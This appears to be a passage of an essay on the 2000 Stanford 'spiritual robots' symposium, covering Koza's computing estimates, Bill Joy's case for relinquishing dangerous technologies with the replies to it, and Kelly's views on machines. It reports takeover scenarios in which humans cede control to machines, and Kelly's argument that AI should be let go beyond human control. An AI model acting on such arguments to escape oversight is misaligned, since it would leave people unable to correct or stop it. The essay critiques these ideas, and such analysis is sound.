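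Koza's publications make the Slashdot version the most likely, because they are consistently confident about design. *Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Algorithms* (Koza 1999), written for a volume in Holland's honour, presented Koza's results as proof that Holland had been right to expect uses for the genetic algorithm in AI. *Human-competitive machine intelligence by means of genetic programming* (Koza 2000), which appeared within weeks of the symposium, claimed that computers could at last write non-trivial programs when people told them "what to do, not how to do it". Bennett and colleagues pointed out that more than a dozen results from different researchers had needed on the order of 10^14 operations, and took this as a reason to expect more results from the same amount of computing.

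Koza had also just bought a much faster computer. His company, Genetic Programming Inc., started it up in July 1999. According to the company's description, it had 1,000 Pentium processors in 500 boxes and needed two 25-ton air conditioners. All 21 of the human-competitive results that the company then counted had come from smaller machines, so it expected the new one to produce more. The purchase suggests that Koza didn't see computing power as a hopeless barrier.

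The new computer produced more results, but they took more computation to reach. Koza's runs on the six recently patented circuits took about 100 petacycles each. In 2002 a run of nearly 29 days led to two new inventions in control engineering, for which his group obtained a patent. At the computer's rate of 30 petacycles a day, that run used about 860 petacycles, or about fourteen minutes of brain time by his measure. The average run in the 1999 list had used a second and a half of brain time.

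Koza describes a series of steps in which each roughly tenfold increase in his group's computing power brought a better kind of result, from toy problems in the late 1980s to patentable inventions in 2002. He sees this as good news because computing power would keep growing under Moore's law. He cautions that the link is only a broad correlation and that work done on different machines is hard to compare.

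His steps also give some support to the people who expected slow progress. If computer speed doubles every eighteen months, it takes five years to increase tenfold. If each step needs ten times the computing, exponential growth in speed brings steady progress of one step every five years rather than an explosion. Nobody knows how many steps there are between a good controller and a mind.

A rough calculation shows how much harder it might be to evolve a mind. Suppose 33 million candidates were enough, and each could be judged on one second of thinking. The run would take 33 million brain-seconds, which Koza's 1,000-processor computer would have needed about 3,000 years to simulate. If each candidate needed a whole day, which still seems short for judging a mind, the run would have taken about 260 million years.

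This was certainly a barrier in 2000. But if computers doubled in speed every eighteen months, the first run would take one year by about 2017 and the second by about 2042. So the amount of computing doesn't by itself rule out intelligent machines by 2100. The weak assumption is that 33 million candidates would be enough. That number worked for small circuits, but a mind could easily need so many more that no realistic growth in speed would make up for it. There is no good way to estimate the number without a theory of how minds work, so Koza's argument leads back to Holland's.

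### Evolve once, copy for nothing

Others on the extropians list thought the brain-second was less of an obstacle than Linksvayer had suggested. Billy Brown replied to him that a computer capable of 10^15 operations a second was already being built for about $100 million. He expected machines costing about $1 million to be that powerful in a decade or so, which is consistent with computing power per dollar doubling every eighteen months. Such a machine could do a brain-second every second.

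Robert Bradbury added that the expensive part of a brain is its training, since the materials cost only a few dollars. Once people understood the training and could copy the result, intelligence would be "very cheap". He expected speech recognition, for example, to move from general-purpose computers to cheap special-purpose chips within a few years. Kurzweil had made a similar point at the symposium about his own speech recognition software. A company needs to train such a program only once and can then sell as many copies as it likes.

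This is right about what happens after the first mind has been evolved. If evolving it took a thousand computers running for a year, a second would cost almost nothing to make, so the original cost would hardly limit the number of minds. But somebody would still have to pay for the first one, and the symposium's question was whether robots would replace humanity by 2100. Copying also doesn't reduce the computing power needed to run a mind. If a mind needs 10^15 operations a second, each copy would need its own computer of that speed.

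Bradbury thought that researchers would manage to build the low-level networks that do particular jobs, such as judging distance, but that the part that decides which network's answer to trust would be harder to build. This is close to Holland's worry about scoring, because something inside the mind has to judge what counts as a good result.

### Three estimates of the brain

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by counting connections, and Moravec by scaling up from the retina. The table lists their figures alongside Koza's. The last column shows how long a 1,000 MIPS computer, the standard of the day according to Moravec, would take to do what the brain does in one second.

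| Estimate | Operations per second | Extra years of doubling, compared with Moravec | One second of thought at 1,000 MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 0 | 28 hours |
| Koza | 10^15 | 5 | 12 days |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 11.5 | 231 days |

The years assume one doubling every eighteen months. If computers doubled in power every year, as Kurzweil and Moravec believed, they would reach Koza's figure a little over three years after Moravec's, and Kurzweil's nearly eight years after Moravec's. The three men also counted slightly different things. Moravec estimated how many instructions an efficient program would need to do the brain's job, while Koza and Kurzweil counted what the brain's own parts do.

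The most optimistic speaker had the highest estimate, and Koza, who expected a long wait, was in the middle. So their estimates of the brain can't explain why they disagreed about the date.

Somebody in the audience asked Kurzweil and Moravec whether an intelligent program from a hundred years in the future would run on a computer from 2000. Both seemed to think it wouldn't, because the computers were too slow and had too little storage. One listener accepted the point about storage but couldn't see why the program wouldn't just run very slowly.

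In principle, the right program would work even on a slow computer. At Koza's figure, though, a 1,000-MIPS computer would need about 114 years to run an hour of the program's thinking, so a researcher who happened to write it in 2000 could not have found out in their lifetime that it worked. This is a good reason to believe that faster chips matter for developing software too.

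## Joy's case for giving up dangerous technologies, and the replies

Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and wanted researchers to give up some of the work in all three. Only robotics depended on thinking machines. Merkle, Moravec, Kurzweil and Holland each gave the Stanford audience a different answer to Joy. The Ceptual Institute attendee noticed tension between Joy and Merkle, who sat side by side for most of the day, but Linksvayer thought the atmosphere "wasn't contentious at all".

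### How Joy came to worry

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, traced his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998 with Kurzweil and John Searle, the philosopher known for the Chinese room argument. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or merge with them, and Searle objected that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil as an inventor. Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy felt sure it understated the dangers.

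Joy was most troubled by a passage Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski argued that people could hand power to machines without meaning to, by letting them make more and more decisions because the results were better. Eventually nobody would understand the systems well enough to run them, and switching them off would amount to suicide. If people did keep control, a tiny elite would hold it and would no longer need anyone else's work. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous, but he "saw some merit in the reasoning".

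He found something similar in Moravec's *Robot*. After a land bridge joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north wiped out almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, because robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people couldn't afford to live. He added that governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output.

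Both arguments assume very capable robots. Until 1999, Joy expected progress in chips to slow in about 2010. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical, and Joy began to expect computers a million times as powerful by 2030. The news also made him take nanotechnology seriously again, about ten years after physicists had persuaded him it might never work.

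### Why knowledge is harder to guard than uranium

Joy based his main argument on a comparison between old weapons and new ones. To build a nuclear weapon, a government needed rare materials and closely guarded information. Chemical and biological weapons programmes also tended to be large, which made them expensive and easier for other governments to detect. Weapons based on genetic engineering, nanotechnology or robotics would need mainly knowledge, which anyone can copy. Companies, not secret military laboratories, were developing most of these technologies, and they had a strong incentive to sell them widely.

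The products could also copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," Joy wrote, but one self-copying machine or organism can become many. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", and at Stanford, according to Slashdot, he spoke of the need to avoid "the democratization of evil". He had given a shorter version of the argument, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000), to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999. He said then that small groups would be able to use the new technologies, and that this made the technologies "inherently much more difficult to control".

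Linksvayer summarised the rest of the talk, unkindly but clearly, as the argument that the world has millions of crazy or evil people, and that if only a few of them made and released something of this kind, everyone would be doomed.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that a million people have the skill and equipment to cause a global disaster, and that each has a one in ten million chance of doing so in any given year. The chance of a disaster is then nearly 10 per cent a year, and over 99 per cent within fifty years. If only a thousand people had the means, the chance over fifty years would be about half of one per cent. This is why Joy worried so much about how many people would have the means. It also suggests that imperfect restrictions can be worth having.

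Joy's argument is weakest where it moves from knowing how to make a weapon to being able to make one. One Slashdot commenter argued that even "obscure religious Japanese cults" could already make such weapons, so Joy's alarm had come too late. But Aum Shinrikyo, the obvious example, is better evidence against Joy. It had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed, and it used a chemical weapon in its deadly 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Written knowledge was not enough, because practical skill takes years to acquire and can't be copied like a file. Joy could rightly answer that he was talking about the coming decades, and that technologies usually get easier to use. But the danger then depends on how quickly the skill required declines, which he did not estimate.

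Joy worried about accidents as well as malice. He told the interviewer Casey Walker that disaster could follow "from bad or good intent and, really, from anyone", including a company that had made a mistake.

### Grey goo as an argument

Joy's main example of an accident was grey goo, which was also the "Low IQ" route to destruction in Hofstadter's opening. Joy took the idea from Eric Drexler, the engineer who had made nanotechnology famous. Drexler had warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen, outcompete real bacteria and reduce the living world to dust in days.

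The speed comes from doubling. If each machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one machine will become about 69 billion in ten hours. At first they would weigh very little, so people might not notice them until a few doublings before the end. Joy concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents".

But the machines can double only while they have energy and the right raw materials, and somebody first has to build one that works outdoors. *The End of the World*, a University of Michigan page of readings on such threats, recommends two *Scientific American* articles from September 2001, by the chemists Richard Smalley and George Whitesides, on why grey goo is unlikely. Smalley thought that a machine couldn't place atoms one at a time, because its "fingers" would be too fat to fit among the atoms and would stick to them. Drexler replied that living cells build complicated molecules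 without any fingers.

Grey goo, the scenario in which tiny self-copying machines consume everything, is the most speculative part of Joy's case. Cells are proof that tiny things can copy themselves, but not that they could consume everything, since bacteria haven't done so in billions of years. Joy could have dropped the scenario without much loss, because natural pathogens already copy themselves.

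### Did Joy say 30 to 50 per cent?

Linksvayer recalled, though not with certainty ("I believe Joy said"), that Joy put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 per cent, not counting other horrible outcomes. Neither the Slashdot summary nor the published excerpts from Kaplan's notes include a number.

The range matches two figures that Joy cites in *Wired*. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of extinction at 30 per cent or more. Kurzweil thought that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through", which puts the risk below 50 per cent. Joy then complains that these estimates leave out horrid outcomes short of extinction. Linksvayer remembered the same qualification, so Joy was very probably repeating this passage. Joy gives no estimate of his own in the article.

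The two figures also don't make a proper range. Leslie's covered the next five centuries, which Joy doesn't mention, while Kurzweil gave no period. "Making it through" is also vaguer than avoiding extinction. Both figures were personal judgements rather than calculations.

Joy adds in a note that Leslie's estimate of the risk would be much higher if one accepted the physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument, according to which we should be reluctant to believe that we are among the very earliest humans. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose you think there is a 1 per cent chance that only 200 billion people will ever live, and a 99 per cent chance that 200 trillion will. If you treat yourself as a random member of the whole human race, you are a thousand times as likely to be among the first 200 billion people with the smaller total as with the larger one. The probability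 of the smaller total then rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent.

A common objection is that a longer history also contains a thousand times as many people, which makes you more likely to exist at all and exactly cancels the effect. Philosophers still disagree about whether this objection is legitimate. Joy called the argument "controversial" in his 1999 talk, and his case doesn't depend on it.

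### What Joy proposed, and what he left out

Joy defined relinquishment as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The government had realised that such weapons would take an enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily, so it would be safer if nobody created them. Treaties then banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

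He wanted to extend this to the new technologies in several ways:

- Governments would agree on what to give up, and inspectors would check laboratories and computer networks.
- Companies would open up their research, in return for new protection for their intellectual property.
- Scientists would take something like a doctor's Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.
- Existing forums, such as the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, would take up the new dangers.

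The history of biological weapons is less encouraging than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme for about two decades. The treaty had no inspection system, and negotiators were still trying to agree on one when Joy spoke. They failed the following year, after the United States rejected the draft. Yet Joy wrote that enforcing relinquishment would take "a verification regime similar to that for biological weapons", only much larger. The chemical weapons treaty, which does have inspectors, would have been a better model.

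According to Linksvayer, Joy also mentioned once at Stanford that companies could be deterred by strict liability, which makes them pay for any damage they cause even if they were careful. In a note to the *Wired* article, Joy had cited David Forrest's argument that no developer of nanotechnology could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so in theory nobody should develop it. Forrest's analysis left only government regulation, which Joy didn't find comforting.

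Liability would probably do too little. A company worth $10 billion can't lose more than $10 billion. If its project had a one in ten thousand chance of ending the world, the expected cost to the company would be only $1 million, and no court would exist afterwards to enforce payment. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, but no insurer could pay for one this large.

Joy never said which experiments should stop, who would decide, or what to do about a country that refused. The Slashdot author found the speech extremely compelling but couldn't tell what form the restraint should take. Joy admitted that people would have to agree on what they wanted before they could know what to relinquish. He also stated the main practical problem with his proposal better than most of his critics did: the new technologies "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses", and checking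 for forbidden work gets harder the more it looks like legitimate work.

### Merkle's case for more research

According to Kaplan's notes in Ceptual Institute's collection, Merkle gave three reasons against relinquishment: people who don't do the research don't understand what they are talking about, bad people will get the technology anyway, and the technology can save lives.

Joy had an answer to each. The research that would reveal whether a technology is dangerous may be the same research that makes it available. He wrote in *Wired* that knowledge differs from uranium because once ideas are out, "they are out". Merkle could reply that much of the work is theoretical and that simulating a machine is much safer than building one, but a sufficiently good simulation is also a design for that machine.

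The objection that bad people would develop dangerous technologies anyway is strong if only one country stops. It is weaker if those people depend on what leading laboratories publish, which was the reasoning behind giving up biological weapons. A ten-year delay could also be useful, even if somebody eventually builds the technology.

Joy wrote that the technologies might cure most diseases and lengthen the average life, but he thought the risk of losing everything outweighed these benefits. The two men were weighing likely benefits to patients against a chance of catastrophe. They disagreed about how large that chance was, and nobody at Stanford had a good way to measure it.

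Merkle wanted to find out whether nanotechnology favoured attack or defence. He gave castles as an example of a mainly defensive technology and nuclear weapons as a mainly offensive one. Slashdot commenters pointed out that the distinction is not clear-cut. The threat of nuclear retaliation has served as a defence, and a lord safe in his castle can leave his neighbours to the invaders. It might be better to compare the cost of stopping an attack with the cost of mounting one. That comparison could change as the technology develops, so a research programme might not settle the question for long.

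### "I'm not sure"

According to the Slashdot summary, Joy asked Merkle whether biological weapons favoured the attacker or the defender, and Merkle answered, "I'm not sure." The Ceptual Institute attendee remembered Joy asking whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, and said Merkle "fudged" his reply. The two argued several times, so both accounts could be right.

The Slashdot author called Merkle's answer, "I'm not sure," embarrassing. One commenter agreed, saying that Merkle was demanding research into a future technology but apparently hadn't checked what people already knew about an existing one. Other readers defended the answer as honest, because no animal has a perfect immune system and no microbe always overcomes immune defenses.

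It was a good question, because biologists had studied disease for more than a century by then. If Merkle couldn't tell from all that work which side had the advantage, it's hard to see why he could tell after a few years of research on nanotechnology. He might have said, as one commenter argued, that biology is messier than machines people design from scratch. The commenter argued that defenders were at a disadvantage in biology because nobody in 2000 could build a microbe from the ground up, but that attackers and defenders would understand nanomachines equally well, and defenders would have far more money. The commenter conceded that attackers would have the advantage of surprise, and that defenders might have to give up everyone's privacy to find them.

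Joy then asked the audience whether nanotechnology favoured offence or defence. A commenter who was there recalled that about half the hall raised their hands for offence and about a third for defence, and that over two-thirds did so when Merkle then asked who thought more study was needed to find out.

The commenter thought Joy had accidentally helped Merkle, and with this audience he probably had. If nobody voted for both offence and defence, about five-sixths of the audience had just expressed an opinion. At least half must therefore have given an opinion and then agreed that more study was necessary. This means many people didn't hold their opinions very firmly.

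But it's easy to vote for more study, and Merkle didn't ask whether the study might be dangerous, as Joy had argued. The fractions are one person's impression of a crowded hall, and the crowd was not typical, since Foresight, Merkle's own organisation, had urged its members to come. If anything, it's surprising that the most popular answer to Joy's two questions favoured his side.

### The broadcast architecture

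Merkle divided the dangers into accidents and deliberate misuse. He had a technical answer to accidents, the "broadcast architecture". When he asked who had heard of it, hardly anyone raised a hand.

A bacterium carries its own building instructions in its DNA, so it can keep multiplying if it escapes from a laboratory. Merkle's machines would carry almost no instructions. A central source would broadcast each step for them to carry out, so any machines that got loose would lose the signal and stop. The operator could also change the instructions at any time.

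Linksvayer was not convinced, and admitted that he had only intuition to go on. His objections were:

- Storage would be very cheap with nanotechnology, so leaving out the instructions would save little, and a receiver might cost more than the memory it replaced.
- It would be simpler and safer to build machines that do one job a set number of times and then "die".
- Machines that can receive good instructions can also receive bad ones, because the software will have security bugs.

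The objection about cost doesn't matter much for safety, because a government could require the broadcast design if it is safer, even if it costs more. Machines that stop working after a set number of jobs are a good alternative for many purposes, but they would need a reliable counter, and a fault in the counter could cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The objection about security is the most serious. Someone who took over the transmitter could control all the machines at once, whereas a bug in a self-contained machine might affect only that machine and its copies. Encryption would reduce this risk, and Merkle, one of the inventors of modern cryptography, was well qualified to provide it.

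None of this stops somebody who wants to do harm. One Slashdot commenter asked what happens when people put the code on the machines anyway. Another compared the design to a seat belt, which is a good idea even though some people won't wear one. That comparison is a fair defence of the broadcast architecture as a precaution, but it doesn't meet Joy's objection, because the malicious few he worried about would build machines without it.

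### Can a society evolve an immune system?

Joy had said that the technologies needed no special materials and could be developed on a small scale. Moravec, whose talk survives in transcript, said that for exactly that reason the possibility of stopping them was "essentially zero". He argued that competition made stopping them even harder, because a company that improves a process slightly grows at the expense of its rivals, and any company that holds back loses business. He recalled the advice given to American manufacturers facing Japanese competition in the 1980s to "automate, emigrate, or evaporate".

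Governments have sometimes stopped profitable technologies, though. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although many companies made and used them, so competition alone doesn't make stopping impossible. This was easier than what Joy proposed, because the factories were large and chemists found substitutes. Moravec's argument is therefore much stronger for work that a few people can do in a small laboratory than for work that still needs a large company.

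He expected society to adapt, as early living things had. The first ones had no immune systems, but when some began to eat others, their prey evolved defences. Dynamite, he said, also reproduces in a sense, because people use books to pass on the knowledge of how to make it, and society has developed ways to limit the damage. If somebody created a disease, most likely in a well-funded military laboratory, "there may be considerable damage", but the world would then mobilise perhaps a thousand times as many people to fight it as had created it.

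The comparison with evolution is less reassuring than it sounds, because immune systems evolved through the deaths of countless organisms without good ones. Life survived this process, but most species did not, and there is only one human species. Dynamite is also a poor match for Joy's fears, since an explosion is over in a moment. Defenders against something that keeps doubling need to be early as well as numerous. If a self-copying machine doubled every day, a ten-day delay would multiply it by about a thousand, which is as large as the advantage Moravec gave the defenders.

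Moravec also suggested that nanotechnology could "cancel out" biotechnology and that robotics could "evade both", since a person who had moved into a machine couldn't catch a disease. This would protect people who had already uploaded, but Joy thought they might well no longer be human, so he saw this outcome as another loss.

According to Kaplan's summary, Kurzweil made the related suggestion that human communication, for example over the Internet, can act as a kind of immune system against the misuse of technology. Presumably he meant that people can warn each other and share remedies faster than a threat spreads. The ILOVEYOU computer worm tested this idea a month later. It reached millions of computers within days, and security companies soon distributed software to remove it. The network helped people recover, but it had also spread the worm, and the remedy arrived after much of the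 damage. Owners could clean their machines and restore their files from backups, but people killed by a misused technology could not be restored in this way.

Joy had considered and rejected such defences in *Wired*. Drexler had proposed filling the world with protective nanomachines, and Joy objected that they might attack the biosphere, as a faulty immune system attacks its own body. He thought that any adequate shield would be at least as dangerous as the threat it was meant to stop, and that nobody could build one in time.

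Joy's objection is good against Drexler's shield, but he went too far in applying it to nearly every defence. A vaccine or an early warning system for outbreaks doesn't resemble a swarm of self-copying guards. An attendee noted on Slashdot that nature had already given us working defences, so defences are clearly possible, and that people need better ones against natural diseases in any case.

### Holland's advice about mistakes

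Holland took the least dramatic position. According to Kaplan's notes, he said that the same types of danger had existed during the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that people had dealt with them by forming bodies to regulate and discuss the technology. He said the main thing was to avoid big, "unrecoverable" mistakes.

Joy drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. The physicists kept building the bomb after the defeat of Germany, the enemy they had feared. A plan for international control reached the United Nations in 1946 and failed. The Pugwash meetings began, in Joy's view, about fifteen years too late. Many discussions took place, but they did not prevent an arms race.

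One of Joy's examples is close to what Holland meant by an unrecoverable mistake. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Joy reports that they reduced the risk to three in a million and went ahead. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that risk would have meant an expected loss of some 7,000 lives, not counting later generations. The three-in-a-million figure is doubtful, because it seems to come from a later interview about the highest risk that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had been willing to accept. Other physicists remembered concluding that such a fire was impossible. Still, the episode shows a weakness in Holland's advice, because a handful of people had to judge in secret whether a mistake would be unrecoverable.

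Holland has a better precedent in biology. In the mid-1970s scientists voluntarily paused some of the first experiments in genetic engineering, met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks, and resumed under safety rules. This largely worked, but the scientists were a small community who mostly knew each other, and there was not yet much money to be made. Joy's problem was that neither condition still held in 2000.

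Holland's rule would also have given Joy some of what he wanted. If a self-copying machine could never be recalled, releasing one would be an unrecoverable mistake, and a body that followed the rule would have to forbid it.

### The mock press release and Kurzweil's concession

Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil asked how many people had seen a certain news story, then read out a fake press release. In the Ceptual Institute attendee's version, Joy was giving up all work on software and hardware because it might harm the world, while a Slashdot commenter remembered Sun Microsystems giving up innovations that made its software "smarter". Everyone laughed, including the Ceptual Institute attendee, who thought Joy was hurt.

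The joke's serious point was that if dangerous knowledge builds on ordinary progress in computing, then Joy's own work contributed to it, and it's hard to say where relinquishment should stop. Joy had already raised the issue of his own role in *Wired*, where he wrote that he might be making tools for "the technology that may replace our species", and that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe that his software made the world more dangerous. He wrote that he could "now imagine such a day may come".

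Less than half an hour later, just before the end, Kurzweil conceded, in the attendee's paraphrase, that going full speed ahead with absolutely everything was probably naive and that some caution was wise. The attendee believed he meant it, and added that the concession "came a little late in the day".

The change was smaller than it may have seemed in the hall. Kurzweil had never claimed that the future was safe. He had quoted Kaczynski in his own book, and his "better than even chance" allows for a very large risk. He disagreed with Joy about the remedy, which he continued to reject.

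Joy spoke last, so softly that the attendee nearly missed what he said. He said that those present didn't realise where the qualities they were discussing came from. The attendee took him to mean qualities like sentience and motivation. Nobody pursued the point, but people crowded round Joy in the hallway for most of an hour afterwards.

### The argument after Stanford

*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a harsher reply on the Extropy website in May, called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier work on the subject. Joy had expected the complaint. He wrote in *Wired* that people who knew about the dangers kept telling him his worries were "old hat", as if knowing about a danger were the same as acting on it.

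In *Promise and Peril* (October 2000), Kurzweil argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight, a position close to Holland's. A few months later, in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001), he again rejected relinquishment but said he shared Joy's concerns about self-replicating technologies, and he called another critic of Joy short-sighted for doubting them. Kurzweil recalled in *The 21st Century* (2001) that Merkle and two colleagues had teased him for prompting Joy's warnings.

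Kurzweil made his best objection in an interview with the American Foundation for the Blind. Joy wanted to keep the good technologies and not develop the dangerous ones, but Kurzweil said they were the same technologies. The laboratory and insights that could cure cancer could also help a terrorist. This objection is very hard to answer if relinquishment means giving up a whole field, but easier if it means giving up particular projects, because two experiments can use the same equipment and carry very different risks. Kurzweil's guidelines would have to distinguish between such experiments as much as Joy's treaties would. By this stage the two men disagreed less about the danger than about whether some knowledge should stay undiscovered.

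The two men discussed it again on 7 December 2001 in the Hoover Institution's *FUTURE SHOCK*, a programme about whether people should embrace such a future or try to stop it. Gina Miller, who posted about the broadcast the following May, guessed that it was filmed on 6 May 2002, but that may be the date it aired.

Two months before the recording, somebody had mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory who had acted alone, though not everyone accepts this. If the FBI was right, Joy had good reason to fear lone individuals. But this one relied on years of training and a government laboratory, not just knowledge, much as Moravec had predicted.

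## Kelly and Drake on living alongside other minds

While Joy and his critics argued about whether people should build dangerous machines, Kelly asked whether the machines would replace people at all, and answered "no way". He introduced himself as a "social observer" rather than a scientist, and said he would spend a minute on each of the six main words in the symposium's title, starting with the last. A transcript of his thirteen-minute talk is in *Spiritual Robots* (Kelly, 2000).

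Kelly later published an essay with the same six steps on his blog, The Technium. It was out by February 2008, when a philosophy club's blog quoted it, but parts of it seem to date from the symposium. Kelly mentions "any person in this room" and says the World Wide Web is less than 2,000 days old, which was barely true on 1 April 2000 if you count from the release of the Netscape browser in October 1994. So some of what the essay adds may come from his notes for the talk.

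### Four hundred generations, then four more

Kelly began with the date in the symposium's title. He counted 25 years to a generation, which makes the 10,000 years since the first cities about 400 generations. People had imagined robots for perhaps eight of those and built electronic computers for two. The year 2100 was four generations away, so the question was whether humanity would "morph into something else" at generation 404. He offered this count only as the right scale for thinking about the question.

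In the essay, Kelly goes further and says that if we became robots by 2100, ours would be the shortest lifespan of any species in the history of life. This mistakes civilisation for our species, which has existed for about 300,000 years, or 12,000 generations. Counting generations also doesn't show that a change is unlikely. Kurzweil and Moravec could accept all of Kelly's numbers, since they believed technology changes much faster than generations do.

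On "humanity", Kelly predicted a "100-year identity crisis". As machines took over things people used to do, people would keep asking, in newspapers, novels and films, what a human is and what humans are good for. He expected people in 2100 to be amazed that anyone in 2000 thought they knew the answers.

If nobody knows what humans are, it's hard to be as sure as Kelly that whatever exists in 2100 will still be human. In the essay he writes that we are "far more likely to redefine ourselves than to disappear". But Moravec hoped that people would come to see machines as their descendants, which is also a redefinition, so Kelly's "no way" and Moravec's "yes" could describe the same future.

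### Do new species replace old ones?

Kelly based his main argument on the next word in the title, "replace". He said that one species very rarely replaces another. A new species usually fits in among the existing ones, which is why the number of species has grown to about two million over four billion years. He attributed most extinctions to comets or "internal troubles" rather than to competitors.

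The fossil record partly supports him. Mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for over 100 million years without displacing them, and took over most of the roles of large land animals only after an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. In *Unsolved Problems*, Bitensky summarises a lecture in which the palaeontologist John Sepkoski described extinction as "making place" for new species. But if new species often need old ones to die first, they aren't simply finding unused niches, as Kelly suggested they do. Well over 99 per cent of all species that ever lived are extinct, so the two million alive today are a poor guide to any one species' chances of survival.

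Competition can also be deadly when two species live in the same way. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew pairs of species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in tubes. When two species depended on the same food, one drove the other to extinction. When he paired the loser with a third species that fed mainly at the bottom of the tube, both survived. Outside the laboratory, the loser usually survives somewhere else. Grey squirrels from America have displaced red squirrels across most of England and Wales, but red squirrels are still common in much of Europe. Kelly's claim therefore holds much better for the whole planet than for any one place.

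Predators are a bigger problem for his argument, because rats, cats and snakes that people brought to islands have wiped out many species there. Moravec's comparison with immune systems also depended on early organisms eating "other things just like themselves", according to organism.earth's transcript.

The worst exception is humanity. Who Are We Now's *About the publication* notes that domesticated animals now far outweigh wildlife and that many species are in catastrophic decline. People mostly took those species' land for farms and cities rather than competing with them for a niche. Neanderthals, whose minds were probably the most like ours, disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe, although researchers still disagree about why. In *Why we need to create AI*, Kelly (2017) attributed our being the only self-conscious species on the planet to "a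 quirk in our evolutionary history", but that is not very reassuring if our ancestors helped to remove the others.

So replacement is fairly rare among species, but much more common when a newcomer is far more capable than the species already there, as the robots discussed at the symposium would be.

### The bet about extinct tools

Kelly said that technologies rarely replace each other either, because people tend to keep the old ones. By 2006 he had strengthened this claim. CogDogBlog's *Not One Tech Extinction* (2011) quotes him as writing that technologies, "unlike species in biology, do not go extinct". He had therefore given up part of the comparison he made at Stanford, where he argued that technology was like biology in this respect.

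The science journalist Robert Krulwich bet that he could find an extinct technology. In *Technologies Don't Go Extinct*, Kelly explains that a technology counted as alive if anyone was still making it new. Krulwich tried carbon paper, parts for steam-powered cars and Paleolithic hammers, but people were still making all of them. According to Physics Today's *Is technology immortal?* (2011), he narrowed his list to radium suppositories, the *corvus* (a plank that Romans used for boarding enemy ships) and the memory device from a 1950s jukebox. Kelly found modern versions of these too, and Krulwich conceded, though Kelly allowed that whether they were the same species might be "a game of semantics".

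Kelly won, but surviving by this standard isn't worth much. A few workshops still make horse-drawn carriages, but cars put most carriage makers out of business. If a few thousand humans were still alive in 2100 on a planet run by machines, humanity would pass Kelly's test for technologies, but most people would still say robots had replaced it.

### Raising robots as good citizens

Kelly borrowed Moravec's phrase "mind children" for "robots" and used it to answer Joy's fear of self-copying machines that nobody could control. Parents train their children for an "inevitable letting-go", he said, and it would be cruel never to let them go. He argued that we should likewise train technology "to be a good citizen" and expect that at times we won't control it. He also proposed a law that a technology's power is proportional to its "out-of-controlness", so a technology that doesn't worry us isn't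 revolutionary enough.

The essay adds that the training would involve giving robots values so that they can make responsible decisions on their own. It also explains "out-of-controlness" as the ability to surprise people and produce new things. This claim is better than the one in the talk, because many powerful technologies, such as power stations, are useful only while engineers keep them under control.

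The comparison with children leaves out a lot. A human child inherits roughly the same emotions as its parents, grows up slowly and can't make a million copies of itself. If one set of parents fails, the rest of society can usually cope. Kelly didn't say how to give a robot good values, or how to check them before releasing it. The argument also applies only to machines that can have values, so it doesn't address engineered viruses or self-copying nanomachines, two of Joy's three fears.

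### The calculator in Kelly's pocket

When Kelly reached the word "spiritual" in the symposium's title, he took out a calculator. He said it was smarter than anyone in the room at arithmetic, but nobody felt threatened because it was so "other". He drew a chart in the air with humans and whales in one region, the guppy and the hamster lower down, and the calculator far off in a corner. He said people would now fill the chart with a million or two million other kinds of mind. Someone, apparently in the audience, then asked whether there was a God "somewhere a mile that way", and Kelly replied that there absolutely was.

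Kelly thought that contact with extraterrestrials was the most spiritual event anyone could imagine, and that it would shake every established religion. He called artificial intelligence "another name for ET", so people needn't wait for astronomers to find extraterrestrials. For Kelly, the spiritual experience belonged to the people who met the machine, so the machine wouldn't have to be conscious, whereas Kurzweil called a machine spiritual because of the experiences it had or claimed to have.

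But an AI is less surprising than an alien would be, because people build AIs and train today's language models on human writing. Contact with aliens would also prove that intelligence had arisen elsewhere, which building an AI can't do.

Kelly has repeatedly used the calculator as an example. Kelly (2017) added the example of squirrels, which can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years. He concluded in the same essay that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he had argued that the differences between machine and human thinking are useful, since a self-driving car won't get distracted as people do.

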